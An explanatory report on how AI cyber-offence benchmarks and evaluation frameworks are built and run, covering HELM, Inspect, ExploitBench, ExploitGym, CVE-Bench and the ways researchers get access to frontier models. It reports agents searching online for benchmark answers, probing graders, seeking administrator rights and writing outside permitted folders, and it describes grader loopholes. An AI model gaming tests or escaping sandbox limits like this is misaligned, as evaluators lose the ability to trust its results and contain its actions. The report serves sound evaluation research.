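HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is designed for broad, transparent comparison of models. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists standardised datasets, a common interface to models from different developers, and measures of qualities other than accuracy, such as efficiency and bias. HELM's leaderboards also publish every request and response, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), so outsiders can check individual answers.

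HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers will maintain it as best they can but will not add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The core software should work for a long time, although individual tests may break as developers withdraw models or change how outside software connects to them. HELM remains useful for rerunning older comparisons, but a group starting a new test in late 2026 has little reason to choose it.

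EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Language Model Evaluation Harness to run many standard academic benchmarks on language models in a consistent way. Besides scoring written answers, it can compute the probability that a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question and count the most probable option as the answer. This helps researchers who study training, because they can test a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. However, developers of closed models often do not reveal these probabilities, and the method does not suit a test in which an agent must break into a server. The Harness therefore fits research on open-weight models better than most of the dangerous-capability testing that governments do.

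*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a newer academic project for evaluating agents. Its software spreads tests across hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The project ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. An AI-assisted review of the logs found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The project's tools overlap with Inspect and Scout, and show that a university project can build serious infrastructure for agents outside the government's framework.

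ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in October 2024 to translate the EU AI Act into technical requirements and test models against them (INSAIT, 2024). If the Act requires a system to be robust, for example, the researchers have to decide what robustness means for a language model and which benchmark measures it, and lawyers or regulators could reasonably decide otherwise. A good score is therefore evidence about a model under the researchers' reading of the Act, but does not establish that the model complies. *COMPL-AI* lists 23 benchmarks and now runs on Inspect, the UK framework, so it is more an addition to Inspect than a competitor.

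Government use of these alternatives is much harder to establish than government use of Inspect. Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI* reports that a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed COMPL-AI at its launch, but this does not show that the AI Office runs it. It is also unclear whether any government safety body runs HELM or the Harness. The evidence for Inspect includes CAISI's own statement, UK AISI's daily use and the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which reports adoption by other government institutions without naming them.

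### Writing for Inspect or for custom software

UK AISI has at times made Inspect compulsory. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues, undated, published under the institute's old name) requires it for every test submitted to the institute's autonomous systems suite. Even where Inspect is optional, writing a test in it saves the government work and reduces the risk that a rewrite changes the scores. Non-profit evaluators have reached similar conclusions. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains why Apollo Research dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo had found converting its tests for partners "quite painful" and saw little sense in solving problems such as secure sandboxing alone.

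The case for custom software is strongest when the test is unusual. A group studying attacks on a browser, for example, may need exact control over how the program starts, crashes and reports what the attacker achieved. Inspect allows custom scorers, tools and sandboxes, but the researchers must learn its conventions and keep up with its frequent changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) dates from 20 May, and the Inspect Evals release of 23 November requires version 0.3.285 or later. If each version number was a release, Inspect averaged more than two releases a week between those dates.

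Groups can avoid much of this conflict by running the environment and the program that checks for success in a container that does not depend on Inspect. A thin Inspect task then sends the prompt, gives the model its tools and collects the result. If Inspect changes, only this task needs repair, and a user of another framework can replace it. Similarly, a package called Inspect Harbor lets users run tasks from Harbor, another evaluation framework, through Inspect without rewriting them. Harbor's tests include Terminal-Bench 2.0. For most academic groups that want a government user, this separation is probably the best choice, provided they run the Inspect version themselves before release and publish its scores alongside those from their own software.

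Inspect supplies only part of what a serious test needs. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide released in June 2026, treats the framework as one of five layers. The others contain the model, control and record calls to model providers, give researchers a platform to work on, and host the largest open-weight models. A university can adopt Inspect in an afternoon but still lack a safe place to test offensive hacking.

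### Relying on a framework owned by a government

A common framework makes it easier for governments to exchange tests and compare results. It could also spread British practice well beyond the UK and the US. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institute showed its playbook to a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU in July 2026. The network completed its first guidance on best practice at about the same time. Shared software can lead testers to follow such guidance routinely, because most will keep the default settings.

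Shared software also spreads mistakes. If Inspect had a fault that mishandled one developer's models, or if a test in the library that both institutes copy were faulty, UK AISI and CAISI could report the same wrong score, and readers might take the agreement as confirmation. A university that writes a version of its test for Inspect therefore has a good reason to keep its original custom software running, since it can offer a partly independent check.

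Dependence on one funder is a more immediate concern. UK AISI began paying Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals in January 2025. That autumn, Arcadia Impact asked for enough money to raise its capacity from 1.5 to 3 full-time staff. Budget limits and a new tax requirement instead cut capacity to 1.2, and private donors supplied $50,000 to cover the gap. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of the donors, argued that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

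Inspect looks more secure than its library did then. More than 240 people have contributed code, its creator works at Meridian Labs rather than in government, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has built its own testing platform on it. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software, so UK AISI could not take existing versions away. If the institute withdrew, somebody would still have to pay for continual repairs. University ownership would not remove that risk, as HELM's move to volunteer maintenance shows. A group that chooses Inspect can reduce the risk by recording the exact version used for each published score and keeping its tasks and grader usable without Inspect.

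## Building the test and its grader

Whichever framework a group chooses, it still has to design the tasks, the grader and the limits on the agent. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University explain these choices in unusual detail in *ExploitBench*. Brumley, who also works at the security company Bugcrowd, recalls in a post for the company that some articles called Anthropic's Mythos model the end of human application security while others called it overhyped. People kept asking his opinion, so he decided to collect data.

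Each of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench gives an agent an old version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with one known security flaw. The agent also receives a short description of the flaw, along with the code change that fixed it. It must use the flaw to take control of the program while V8's normal protections are switched on. Google offers outside researchers $10,000 for the first working attack on each flaw, so the tasks resemble professional work. Because the agent is given the flaw, ExploitBench measures only its ability to exploit flaws, not to find them.

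### Partial credit for 16 steps

Most earlier benchmarks record a pass or a fail. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks and passes an agent if its input crashes the program. A crash shows that the agent reached the flaw, but an attacker who wants to run their own code still has most of the work ahead. If a benchmark passes only complete attacks, weaker models all score zero, and a government can't see when one of them is getting closer to a complete attack. Lee and Brumley therefore grade 16 separate steps in five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top.

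| Tier | Steps | What the agent has to demonstrate | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its file runs the faulty part of the code | Records which lines ran |
| 4 | 3 | The flaw has a visible effect | Compares the flawed and repaired versions |
| 3 | 4 | Controlled use of memory inside V8's protective sandbox | Sets random challenges |
| 2 | 5 | Access to memory outside that sandbox | Sets random challenges |
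| 1 | 2 | Control over what the program does next, then running its own code | Checks for random values chosen for that round |

An agent can submit any number of files and keeps credit for every step it has demonstrated at least once. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard averages the share of steps completed per run. A complete attack counts as all 16 steps.

An average score doesn't show which tiers the points came from. The five steps in Tiers 5 and 4 make up 31% of the total, so a model that can trigger every flaw but do nothing further with any of them could score about the same as Kimi K3 did in July, 32%. The two lowest steps are very easy because the agent has seen the repair and knows which lines were faulty. All nine models in the original experiment reached Tier 5 on at least 38 tasks. Anyone using the average should also ask for the number of tasks completed at each tier.

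### Grading by program

The agent may change and rebuild its own copy of V8 to study the flaw, but the grader uses clean copies that the agent cannot alter. For Tier 4, the grader runs the submitted file on both the flawed and the repaired versions. If only the flawed version crashes, the file has probably triggered the right flaw. For the higher tiers, the grader sets a challenge that should require the skill being tested. For example, to test whether an attack can read protected memory, it places a random number there and checks whether the submitted code can return it.

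The grader runs three rounds, with new random values and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the attack succeeds in all three. An attack that works 80% of the time passes all three about 51% of the time (0.8³), if the rounds are independent. Lee and Brumley accept that this undercounts unreliable attacks. The rule is less strict in practice because agents can resubmit. Five submissions of that attack would raise its chance of credit to about 97%.

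Randomisation mainly guards against contamination, since write-ups of the flaws are public. An attack that copies a memory address from a write-up fails when the layout changes. However, a model that had memorised an entire attack, including the step that finds the new addresses, would still pass. Lee and Brumley saw agents reusing general techniques rather than reproducing known attacks, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation on every task.

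Having a second AI model judge from the transcripts whether each attack worked would take much less engineering. Lee and Brumley decided against this because the judge's biases and mistakes would affect the score. A judge may also accept an agent's claim to have completed a step it has only described. Their grading program always gives a submission the same result for a given random seed. That makes it more suitable as a training reward, and probably easier to defend if a developer challenges a regulator's decision.

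The disadvantage is that the grader is highly specialised. It includes about 1,000 lines of code built into V8, so a test for another browser engine would need its own version. It also requires attacks to end in one particular way, so it rejects some real attacks that end differently.

### Fixed versions, a turn limit and three conditions

Old software is difficult to rebuild because it depends on many other packages, and a build script often downloads whatever versions are current. The flaw may then behave differently, or the build may fail. CyberGym and ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities, both had trouble with this. ExploitBench keeps the operating system, its packages, V8's source code and everything V8 depends on at the versions used in the original experiment. Each task's container also holds nine ready-made builds of V8 and takes up about 80 gigabytes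 uncompressed, so the full set could fill more than three terabytes.

ExploitBench stops a run after 300 turns. A turn is one reply from the model and the tool use it requests. A spending limit would leave expensive models with fewer attempts, and a time limit would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day. Among models that reached the same tier, the number of turns needed varied by at most a factor of about two, while the time taken varied more than tenfold. Turns are still not perfectly equal, because some models wrote about three times as much per turn as others and the instructions encourage agents to request several tool uses at once.

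Lee and Brumley also wanted to separate a model's ability from the help its scaffold provides. In the main condition, every model gets the same plain scaffold, instructions and tools. In the coached condition, the scaffold also prompts the model to submit after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate its work when three-quarters of the turns are gone, and to continue if it stops early. The third condition uses the developer's own scaffold, and they tried it only with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex tool. They treat the main condition as the headline result because some models follow reminders better than others, and following reminders is not a hacking skill.

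### Results for nine models

Eight of the nine models were publicly available; the exception was Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model attempted every task three times in the main condition and three times with coaching, and GPT-5.5 made three more attempts at each task with Codex. That gives 41 × (9 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 2,337 runs, which Lee and Brumley call episodes. For each model and tier, the table shows the number of tasks, out of 41, on which the model completed at least one step in that tier in any of its three main-condition runs. The last column shows the number of complete attacks, in which the agent ran its own code.

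| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
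| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test based on Tier 4 would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks to 27. A test based on complete attacks would have given Mythos 18 and every other model zero. The intermediate tiers show that four public models could already control memory inside V8's sandbox on 10 to 16 tasks, while three others never did. GPT-5.5 earned its single Tier 1 result by redirecting the program without getting its own code to run. Using Codex, it completed the attack on that task.

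The table reports the best of three runs, so it shows what a model can do rather than what it usually does. On the 18 tasks that Mythos completed, it typically succeeded in two of the three runs. A government looking for dangerous capabilities has good reason to count the best run, but should compare only models that had the same number of attempts.

Coaching raised the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed about three times as often. Mythos went from 18 complete attacks to 16. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post, that Mythos completed 21 different tasks across the two conditions, so it completed only 13 in both. The drop of two is probably chance, given that much variation between sets of runs.

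After the experiment, Lee and Brumley ran a program that searched transcripts for eleven kinds of suspicious behaviour and other problems. They report its findings for 615 of the 1,107 main-condition runs, without identifying the models. The program raised 21 serious alerts and 444 medium ones. In 429 cases, an agent's submission contained a fixed memory address that it had guessed or discovered earlier, and none of these submissions earned credit in the randomised rounds. Nineteen of the serious alerts were for agents looking for information about the grader or trying to gain administrator rights, and the other two were for attempts to write outside the permitted folder. The environment blocked all 21.

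The 429 cases are good evidence that a test like this needs randomised checks. The audit is weaker evidence that no cheating succeeded, because fixed rules catch only the kinds of cheating somebody anticipated. Lee and Brumley also read some transcripts by hand.

### ExploitGym and the meaning of success

ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets in exploiting a flaw, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how many flaws agents can turn into complete attacks. It comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other research institutions, with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each environment contains a flag that an agent can read only by running code with powers the agent should not have.

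To pass, an agent must capture the flag using the flaw it was given. An AI judge reads the transcript to decide whether the agent used that flaw. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the given flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the given flaw. Mythos Preview was therefore 8% ahead on total flags and 31% ahead on flags captured as intended.

Wang and colleagues found two main reasons for the difference. Usually, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it decided the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Both show skill, and a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. So a government that wants to know whether a model can break into software should look at all 226, while a company deciding how urgently to repair one flaw needs the stricter count. A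 benchmark can serve both by publishing the two figures, as ExploitGym does.

ExploitBench may have a related weakness. Lee and Brumley say its grader is designed to align with the intended flaw, but they describe the checks for the top three tiers as running on the flawed version of V8. An old version usually contains other flaws that V8's developers have since fixed. If the grader makes no further comparison, an agent that used one of those flaws would get full credit. ExploitGym shows that strong agents look for such alternatives.

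A program can check a flag, but it can't easily work out which flaw an agent used, so Wang and colleagues had some reason to use an AI judge in ExploitGym. They tested two judges against human experts on 58 transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Both judges then graded most of the successful runs, and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos's runs. In the test, it had wrongly accepted an unrelated flaw in two of the 28 transcripts it should have rejected. At that rate, about five of Mythos's 157 successes would be wrong, although the sample is small and this is only a rough estimate.

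ExploitGym's main results also come from runs with standard security protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The results without protections are a better measure of the models' skill, while those with protections are a better measure of the immediate danger.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All their experiments together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, so the 157 that Mythos solved could be a small share of the solvable tasks or most of them.

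### CVE-Bench as a simpler design

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) avoided that uncertainty in *CVE-Bench* by building a working attack for each of the 40 tasks. Each attack took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work, including setting up the software, so the whole benchmark took roughly 200 to 960 hours. The tasks use severe, publicly known flaws in web applications such as online shops and WordPress plugins. Agents attempt each task with either a short description of the flaw or no information about it.

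In CVE-Bench, an agent passes if it achieves any one of eight goals, which include making the site unreachable, changing its database and logging in as the administrator. A program checks each goal directly, for example by loading the home page or looking up the administrator's last login. CVE-Bench gives no partial credit, but it loses little by this if Lee and Brumley are right that an attack on a web application is essentially a single step. A group with limited time could reasonably start with a similar design.

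CVE-Bench's simple grader also leaves gaps. It checks only the result, so it passed an agent that logged in to a payroll system as administrator through a flaw in the login form that was easier to find than the one in the task description. Zhu and colleagues also put the grader in the same container as the web application, where an agent that took over the server might be able to interfere with it. They prohibited attacks on the grader, but some agents still wasted time studying it.

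Later auditors found problems with the original scoring. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that improve themselves, describes two rounds of repairs. Version 2.0 corrected faults in the design, and version 2.1.0 changed one of the goals from uploading a file to running code on the server. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Signs of a badly built test

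The score depends heavily on the scaffold. Using GPT-4o, one scaffold solved 2.5% of CVE-Bench's tasks and the best solved up to 13%.

ExploitBench has this problem too, despite its three conditions. Lee and Brumley argued that the public models failed to reach the higher tiers because they lacked the reasoning, not because they ran out of turns. Their evidence was that failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But a run in the main condition also ends when the model stops on its own. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two newer open-weight models up to 2,000 turns under that rule and found that more than 90% of runs ended because the model stopped.

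Kang and colleagues then made the models continue. On the 21 tasks that Mythos had completed, one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, completed 53.3% of the steps, up from 32.4%, when the scaffold told it to keep working and summarised its long history. It reached 67.0% when the scaffold also gave it a fresh start after it repeatedly tried to stop, and recorded its claims that a step was impossible as unproven. With ordinary summaries, the models later completed a step they had declared impossible in 11% to 14% of the cases compared.

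Giving up early therefore explains part of the models' poor results, though probably not most. Across all 41 tasks, ordinary continuation raised MiMo's average only from 3.0 to 5.4 of the 16 steps, and progress slowed sharply as runs went on. Early stopping also affected results on ExploitGym, where Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, partly because the newer model often decided that a flaw was unusable and quit. A builder can check for this by counting the failed runs that ended with most of their budget unused.

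**An agent can satisfy the grader without having the skill being tested.** Early prototypes of ExploitBench had two such loopholes. An agent could read the grader's secret values from the disk, or fake a crash by making the program exit with the same code as a crash. Lee and Brumley removed the functions that made this possible. CAISI found similar loopholes in its version of CVE-Bench. Before release, a builder should check that the grader passes a known working attack and rejects several deliberate fakes.

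**Tasks soon become too easy for new models.** When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public benchmark for building attacks was hard enough to measure it, according to Cheng and colleagues. ExploitBench and ExploitGym filled that gap in May. By July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were again becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 90% on the first version of CVE-Bench in February 2026, less than a year after its publication, although loopholes in that version may have raised the score.

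In its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after the benchmark appeared. The score suggests every task is solvable, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model. ExploitGym still left room for improvement, since Astra scored 42.4%, according to OpenAI figures that the security vendor Penligent reproduced.

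ExploitBench is easy to extend, because a script can build a new environment from the identifier of a V8 flaw. OpenAI built its own set from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on the public tasks. Memorised material could explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder, since the public set came from a list of flaws chosen for research on working attacks. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to test a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public.

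## Getting access to frontier models

A benchmark is of little use until someone can run the right models on it, and developers often offer several versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues first ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters off, and it solved 120 of the 898 tasks. When they restored the filters and used their default instructions, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools. In the remaining runs, the agent made an average of 4.4 valid requests to the model and never got beyond exploring the target. A group with an ordinary account could easily have mistaken the effect of the filters for an inability to write exploits, and reported that GPT-5.5 cannot write them.

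### Levels of access

The levels below run roughly from the least control over the model to the most.

| Access | What a group can measure | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get from a released model | The developer, or a government that restricts the model |
| Donated credits | The same, with more tasks or repeat runs | The developer |
| Researcher programme | The same, sometimes with permission for riskier work | The developer |
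| Collaboration agreement | An unreleased model | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
| System-level safeguards off | What the model can do without the developer's filters | The developer |
| Full weights | All of the above for that model, plus its internal activity and the effects of retraining it | Nobody, once the group has a copy |

Lee and Brumley reached eight of the nine models in *ExploitBench* through the developers' public interfaces. Their GPT-5.5 runs got much further than the filtered runs on ExploitGym. Either OpenAI's filters reacted differently to the two tests, or the researchers' account had an exemption that the paper does not mention. Anyone publishing a score from a public interface should state whether filters were active and how many runs they stopped.

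Developers can cut off or limit a research group's access by suspending its account, retiring a model or tightening the model's filters, and governments can also intervene. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that the controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. University teams often include foreign students, so some members of even an American group could have lost access. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner.

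Donated credits don't let researchers see anything that a paying customer couldn't, but they pay for more runs. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley credits to test its models. They write that the company had no part in the measurements, although Anthropic's account of who ran the tests differs. At the average costs they report, three main-condition runs of every task with the four Anthropic models cost about $33,000, with Mythos Preview accounting for three-quarters of that. They collected five runs per task for Anthropic's models and three for everyone else's, but to keep the comparison fair, they counted only the three Anthropic runs with the lowest identification numbers. Otherwise, a best-of-several score would favour whichever developer gave the most credits.

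Researchers can apply to AI developers' programmes for help with model access. Cheng and colleagues direct people who want to build cyber evaluations to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered grants of up to $1,000 in credits. That could pay for running a small question set, but running GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench's main condition cost roughly $6,300.

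Some programmes also relax the filters for security researchers. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which switch off system-level safeguards for approved work. Refusals learned in training remain, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times on safety grounds. Anthropic introduced its programme to block suspicious activity more aggressively without also blocking defenders. If developers keep tightening their default filters, unverified university accounts will become less useful for this kind of test.

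Access to unreleased models usually requires a private agreement. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic. None of the eight public models completed an attack in the main condition, so without Mythos readers could not have told whether the tasks were hard or impossible. Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access and helped run some of the tests.

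Full weights give a group the most control, but a group that runs a model itself can make mistakes in setting it up. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its installation worked. For the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. A university that missed such a detail might wrongly attribute low scores to the model.

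### The gap between universities and governments

CAISI can test a closed model with and without its system-level safeguards. It measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with those safeguards disabled, then measured the models' safeguards on the public versions. It did not remove the refusals that every model had learned in training, so its capability scores may still be too low where a model refused a task.

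ExploitGym shows that universities can get similar access for a single project. However, the two programmes Wang and colleagues used cover only cybersecurity, so they don't help a group building a test of biological knowledge. The developer also approves each applicant. CAISI and UK AISI have standing agreements with several developers and can begin testing before a model's release, whereas a university group normally has to negotiate again for each unreleased model.

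The gap is much smaller for open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model from Hugging Face, as any university could, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the interfaces of the developers or other hosting companies. This kept its private questions away from those companies, which is a good reason for a university with a held-out benchmark to do the same. The remaining obstacle is hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips.

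### Three ways round the gap

**The developer runs the test.** Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The researchers got results for a model they might not otherwise have reached, but gave up some control over the testing. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos received adjusted instructions through an additional file, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic's two models were also the only ones to get a longer trial, which Wang and colleagues attribute to cost. Mythos solved 204 tasks with six hours per task and 157 with the standard two hours.

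Researchers don't have to trust a developer as much when they can grade its results themselves. ExploitBench's grader needs only the file the agent submitted, so researchers can regrade every submission on their own machines. They still can't tell from those files whether the developer made extra attempts and left out the bad ones. A written agreement should therefore fix the instructions and the number of runs in advance, require the developer to share every transcript, and let the group publish whatever it finds. Other researchers may see less than the group does, since Lee and Brumley released transcripts only for the public models.

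**A government body runs the test.** The university can then benefit from the government's access without an agreement of its own, but the government controls the settings instead of the developer. For example, CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench with a feature called AutoNudge switched on. This appears to match Lee and Brumley's coached condition, so CAISI's score for Mythos Preview is not a repeat of their headline result. The university also has no automatic right to the transcripts or even the score.

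A group that tests open-weight models itself controls every setting and can publish without asking anyone, but it learns less about the most capable systems. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, which is long in this field.

These approaches work better together. A group can develop its test on an open-weight model, then ask the developer or government to run that model alongside the closed ones. If the two scores for the open-weight model differ, the cause is probably the settings or the software. Such differences can arise even when the benchmark is nominally the same. For example, the two government scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench were 21% and 24%.

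### Access rules in late 2026

The American rules begin with an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, drawing on a classified benchmarking process. The order does not mention CAISI, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in this part of the work.

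The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it does not prevent a university from becoming a trusted partner. But the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the order gives nobody an enforceable right to it. A university group whose test was used in the classified process might also need a security clearance to see the results.

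The framework remains secret, so a university can't check whether it qualifies for anything under it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. The White House's cyber office later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The open questions Conner lists include who may see the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

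On 26 June OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Academic groups outside the preview had to wait for access, even though the model was already in use.

UK AISI relies on agreements with individual developers. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, neither legally binding. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. Microsoft and UK AISI will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how conversational systems treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft will also work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and methods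 for adversarial testing. Microsoft mentions research institutions as part of the wider effort but does not offer them access under either agreement. An academic group could still benefit if one of the institutes chose to run the group's test.

The EU's rules go furthest towards giving outside evaluators access. The Commission first obtained access to Mythos by agreement, which it confirmed on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The main provisions for other evaluators are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed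 or a genuine search finds nobody suitable.

Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model after release. This includes the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Developers can provide access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their selection criteria, and they may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. The training restriction is valuable to a university with a held-out benchmark, because running a private test on a company's servers means showing the company the questions.

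Academic groups can qualify under these terms, but the code reserves no places for them. The developer writes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough, so it could meet its commitment with a few commercial firms. The code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Separately, the AI Office can appoint outside experts for its own evaluations, whether or not the developer has signed.

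### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

A group without special permission takes a risk when it tries to defeat a developer's safeguards. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass protections or produce malicious code, which some safety tests require. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritise cases under this and other criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. ExploitBench's agents attack software in the researchers' own containers, so such work should be safe. Probing a developer's live service is harder to classify.

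Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous biological advice may not count as security research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed a published disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, and could work by having an independent body, such as a university, vet applicants or by offering a fair appeal. Both are meant to help researchers who might otherwise avoid important tests or soften their criticism for fear of losing access. *In-House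 Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added proposals for standard flaw reports and a shared centre to pass them on, since one attack may work on several companies' models.

A researcher's attempts to extract an exploit from a model can look much like a criminal's, and criminals could pose as researchers. Developers' verification programmes therefore check people before relaxing the filters for them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it lets companies choose their own examiners. Vetting by an independent body would reduce this problem, although developers would have to trust its judgement.

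The EU code contains a partial safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise appears to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted, so a university that tests a model through an ordinary account may have no protection.

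### Access beyond inputs and outputs

Most outside testing is black-box, meaning the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little for a serious audit. A tester who gets no harmful answers may not have found the right prompt. Access to the model's internal activity lets a tester search for weaknesses more systematically, and permission to retrain the model lets them check whether a dangerous ability is missing or just hidden.

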